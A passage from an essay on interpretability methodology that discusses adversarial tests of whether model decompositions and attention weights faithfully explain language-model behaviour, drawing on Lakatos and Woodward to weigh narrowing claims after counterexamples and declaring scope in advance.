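Bushnaq and colleagues want robustness so that explanations of single texts combine into an explanation of the model. If one set of parts explains the model's output on one text and another set explains its output on a second, the two sets together should still reproduce both outputs. They will not if the parts for the second text change the output on the first.

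They also argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. A network can contain many circuits that are inactive on a given text but still add a little noise. If 1,000 such circuits each add 0.01 or −0.01 at random, the total is typically about 0.3 in magnitude, which is harmless. If an adversary removes all the negative ones, the total is about 5, but it would be misleading to say that the model was using those circuits.

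They solve this by making the adversary use the same r values for every text in an evaluation batch. The noise has different signs on another text, so noise from the roughly 500 remaining circuits adds up to about 0.2 there instead of 5. Shared r values can do serious damage only by exploiting a flaw that affects many texts, so the failure at 160 steps is probably more serious than noise in one text. But the adversary sets tens of thousands of values and could partly fit them to 128 texts. Applying the ablations it found to a new batch would show how much of the damage is systematic.

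The researchers have no general answer to how robust a description must be to count as faithful. They suggest looking at the ablations people will want to make and the texts they care about. If the shorter description fails only under a very particular combination of ablations on a very particular text, they would still call it "mostly" faithful, because it predicts nearly everything of interest.

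That is a sensible standard for someone who edits a model by hand, for example to remove its knowledge of biology. It is less reassuring if an optimizer chooses which parts to remove, because its search can arrive at the same strange combinations as the adversary, even though nobody intends harm.

### Which adversaries count against attention

An older dispute concerned the same restriction. In many text classifiers, an attention layer gives each word a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Researchers often presented the heavily weighted words as the reason for the classifier's decision. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this reading on recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time. For each text, they left the rest of the network unchanged and searched for the attention weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by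 at most 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering.

Jain and Wallace often found different attention weights that left the network's prediction about the same. In one negative film review, the network had attended mainly to "waste". The search moved the attention to other words, above all "was", and the network remained just as sure that the review was negative. They concluded that it is misleading to present "waste" as the reason. The exceptions included the records of patients with diabetes, which tend to contain a few decisive words. Jain and Wallace also conceded that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce the new weights.

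Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, made that concession central to their argument. They argued that because the attention layer is trained together with the rest of the network, weights inserted from outside don't describe anything the network would do. They also argued that the search had too much freedom, because it could choose new weights for each text separately. An average review in one dataset has 179 tokens, which gives the search 179 numbers to adjust to keep a single output fixed. They therefore accepted only one kind of adversary, a complete second network trained on the whole dataset to copy the first network's predictions while attending to different words.

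Wiegreffe and Pinter trained such a network on each of the four datasets. Its attention differed from the original's by at least 0.4 on average, on a scale that ends at 0.69, while its predicted probabilities differed by only 0.014 to 0.036. They concluded that Jain and Wallace had exaggerated how easily attention can be manipulated, but agreed that researchers shouldn't treat attention as the one true account of a decision.

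They also gave both sets of attention weights to a simple classifier that processes each word separately. The table shows its F1 score, which is 1 for perfect detection.

| Weights supplied | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| From the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

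On the film reviews, the adversary's weights did worse than equal weights. So the original attention carries information about which words matter that the adversary's usually lacks, except on anemia. But weights can carry this information without being the reason for the network's decision.

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, object that the new adversary has too little freedom because it has to copy the first network's mistakes as well as its correct answers, which pushes it towards the same patterns in the data and so towards similar attention. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method failed to produce different attention on question answering and inference tasks. Either attention is harder to replace on these tasks, or the training wasn't good enough to find a replacement. Chaszczewicz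 (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, still described the debate as unresolved.

Much of the disagreement is about what the original claim was. If the claim was that the network can reach this decision only by giving these words high weights, Jain and Wallace refuted it for many texts. If it was that any network trained to make these predictions will attend to roughly these words, only a trained network that attends to different words can refute it. Few researchers who highlighted words in earlier papers said which claim they meant. Wiegreffe and Pinter and Bushnaq and colleagues both prevent the adversary from tailoring its choice to one text, and both justify this restriction by a reason that doesn't depend on the result, which makes it much easier to accept than a restriction whose only merit is that it saves the claim.

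Wiegreffe and Pinter also dropped two news datasets because attention barely helped there, improving F1 over equal weights by 0.004 and 0.008. This is a good reason, since attention can hardly explain a decision that doesn't depend on it. But they kept the short film reviews, where attention improved F1 by 0.009, so the cutoff looks arbitrary. It didn't favor their argument, though, because the short reviews were the dataset on which their adversary could change attention most freely.

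### Ways to keep a refuted claim

The philosopher Imre Lakatos classified the ways mathematicians respond to a counterexample. His main example is Euler's formula, the claim that a polyhedron's vertices minus its edges plus its faces always equal 2. A picture frame with mitred corners has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0. A cube with a smaller cube on top, which Campbell describes in *Grappling with Monsters*, gives 3.

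*Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963) distinguishes several responses to a counterexample besides abandoning the claim. The table applies four of them to the picture frame and to the claim that 26 attention heads explain how GPT-2 small chooses between two names, which did badly on prompts that mention kisses and necklaces.

| Response | Euler's formula | The 26 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Monster-barring | A frame isn't really a polyhedron | Giving a kiss isn't really giving |
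| Piecemeal exclusion | True except for solids with holes | True except for kisses and necklaces |
| Strategic withdrawal | True for convex solids | True for drinks and computers |
| Lemma-incorporation | True for solids that meet a condition the proof uses | True where the other heads pass on nothing that affects the choice |

Monster-barring redefines a word after a counterexample appears, and a defender can repeat it indefinitely. Piecemeal exclusion removes only the known failures. For the 26 heads, it wouldn't remove even all of those, since several of the worst sentences were about a basketball. Strategic withdrawal is safer, but it may exclude many cases where the claim was true.

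Lemma-incorporation finds the step in an argument that fails for a counterexample and makes that step a condition of the claim. For example, a well-known proof of Euler's formula removes one face of a polyhedron and stretches the rest flat. A picture frame can't be stretched flat this way, so the theorem is restricted to shapes that can. Mechanism claims rarely have proofs, but they do have steps, and a researcher can look for the one that failed. The resulting condition applies to inputs nobody has tried, and others can measure whether it holds. The length limit for a shortened bilinear formula is such a condition, since it comes directly from the terms the formula omits. In a passage quoted in *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009), Lakatos adds that counterexamples can become examples in a new field of inquiry. For a language model, that might mean finding a second mechanism that handles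 the excluded sentences.

A narrower claim can still be a good explanation. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward argues that a generalization can be explanatory even if it holds only over a limited range of changes. For example, a spring pulls back with a force proportional to how far it is stretched, up to a limit. Within that limit, the rule explains the force because it correctly predicts how the force would change if the stretch were different.

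On this view, a narrowed claim should still predict the effects of changes that nobody has made yet. "These heads choose the name whenever the object is a drink" meets this standard because a researcher can substitute new names, drinks and places. "These heads choose the name in the 400 sentences where we checked" fails it because it covers only sentences that have already been tested. Woodward also treats the range of changes a claim covers as a matter of degree, so narrowing a claim weakens it even when the narrowing is justified.

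### Every input or ordinary inputs

The best reason to test a claim on every input is that someone may want to rely on it as a guarantee, for example that a certain part of a model never activates unless the user asks for code. Attackers will look for exceptions, however rare or odd. The text that models read also keeps changing, and much of it is now the output of programs and other models, which older collections of human writing hardly represent. Pearce et al. and Bushnaq et al. both warn that explanations built from a particular dataset may describe a model poorly on other data.

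One argument for testing explanations on ordinary inputs is that training optimizes a model's behavior on a certain range of text, and its behavior outside that range is largely a side effect. An explanation that also had to cover the side effects could become nearly as long as the list of weights. Perhaps the strongest argument is that a test on every input would refute almost every short claim about a large model, so it couldn't separate a useful approximation from a bad one. A researcher choosing between two labels for a latent learns nothing from a test that both labels fail.

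People also disagree about how much one failure should reduce trust in other explanations of the same model. Tutek and Šnajder contrast Cynthia Rudin's view, that even a small share of misleading explanations makes the rest untrustworthy, with Zachary Lipton's, that a model may still deserve trust if people would make mistakes on the same cases. A failure on gibberish reduces trust even on Lipton's view, since people don't make comparable mistakes on it.

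For most labels and circuits, ordinary text is the better default scope, because researchers want to know what training taught the model. A claim used as a safeguard needs to cover inputs beyond ordinary text. Researchers can't narrow it to ordinary text after a counterexample, because an attacker will keep using the inputs it no longer covers.

### Scope before and after the search

Declaring a claim's scope before searching for counterexamples specifies which inputs could refute it. If the declared scope is English sentences, a failure on gibberish does not refute the claim. If the researcher adds "English sentences only" after seeing that failure, the claim is the same but the evidence for it is weaker, because many other restrictions would also have excluded the failure.

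Suppose a claim fails on 5 of 200 texts, at random. The researcher considers 20 plausible restrictions, such as "no code" or "no proper names", each of which excludes half of all texts. Each restriction has a 1 in 32 chance of removing all five failures. If the 20 are independent, there is a 47 percent chance that at least one will. The narrowed claim then holds on all the remaining texts, even though the restriction has nothing to do with the failures.

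Testing the claim on new texts would reveal this. Among 200 new texts that satisfy the restriction, the claim would still fail on about five, and the chance of seeing no failures is below 1 percent. Narrowing a claim after a counterexample is therefore legitimate if the researcher treats the result as a new claim and tests it on new inputs, searching for counterexamples at least as thoroughly as before. The earlier failure should stay in the published record so that readers know what the claim used to cover.

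The same applies to the tolerance and the strength of the adversary. Bushnaq and colleagues do not say how robust a decomposition must be to count as faithful, so their results at 20 and 160 steps neither confirm nor refute a definite claim. A later study could fix the number of steps, the largest acceptable divergence and the kinds of text in advance, so that its decomposition could fail the test.
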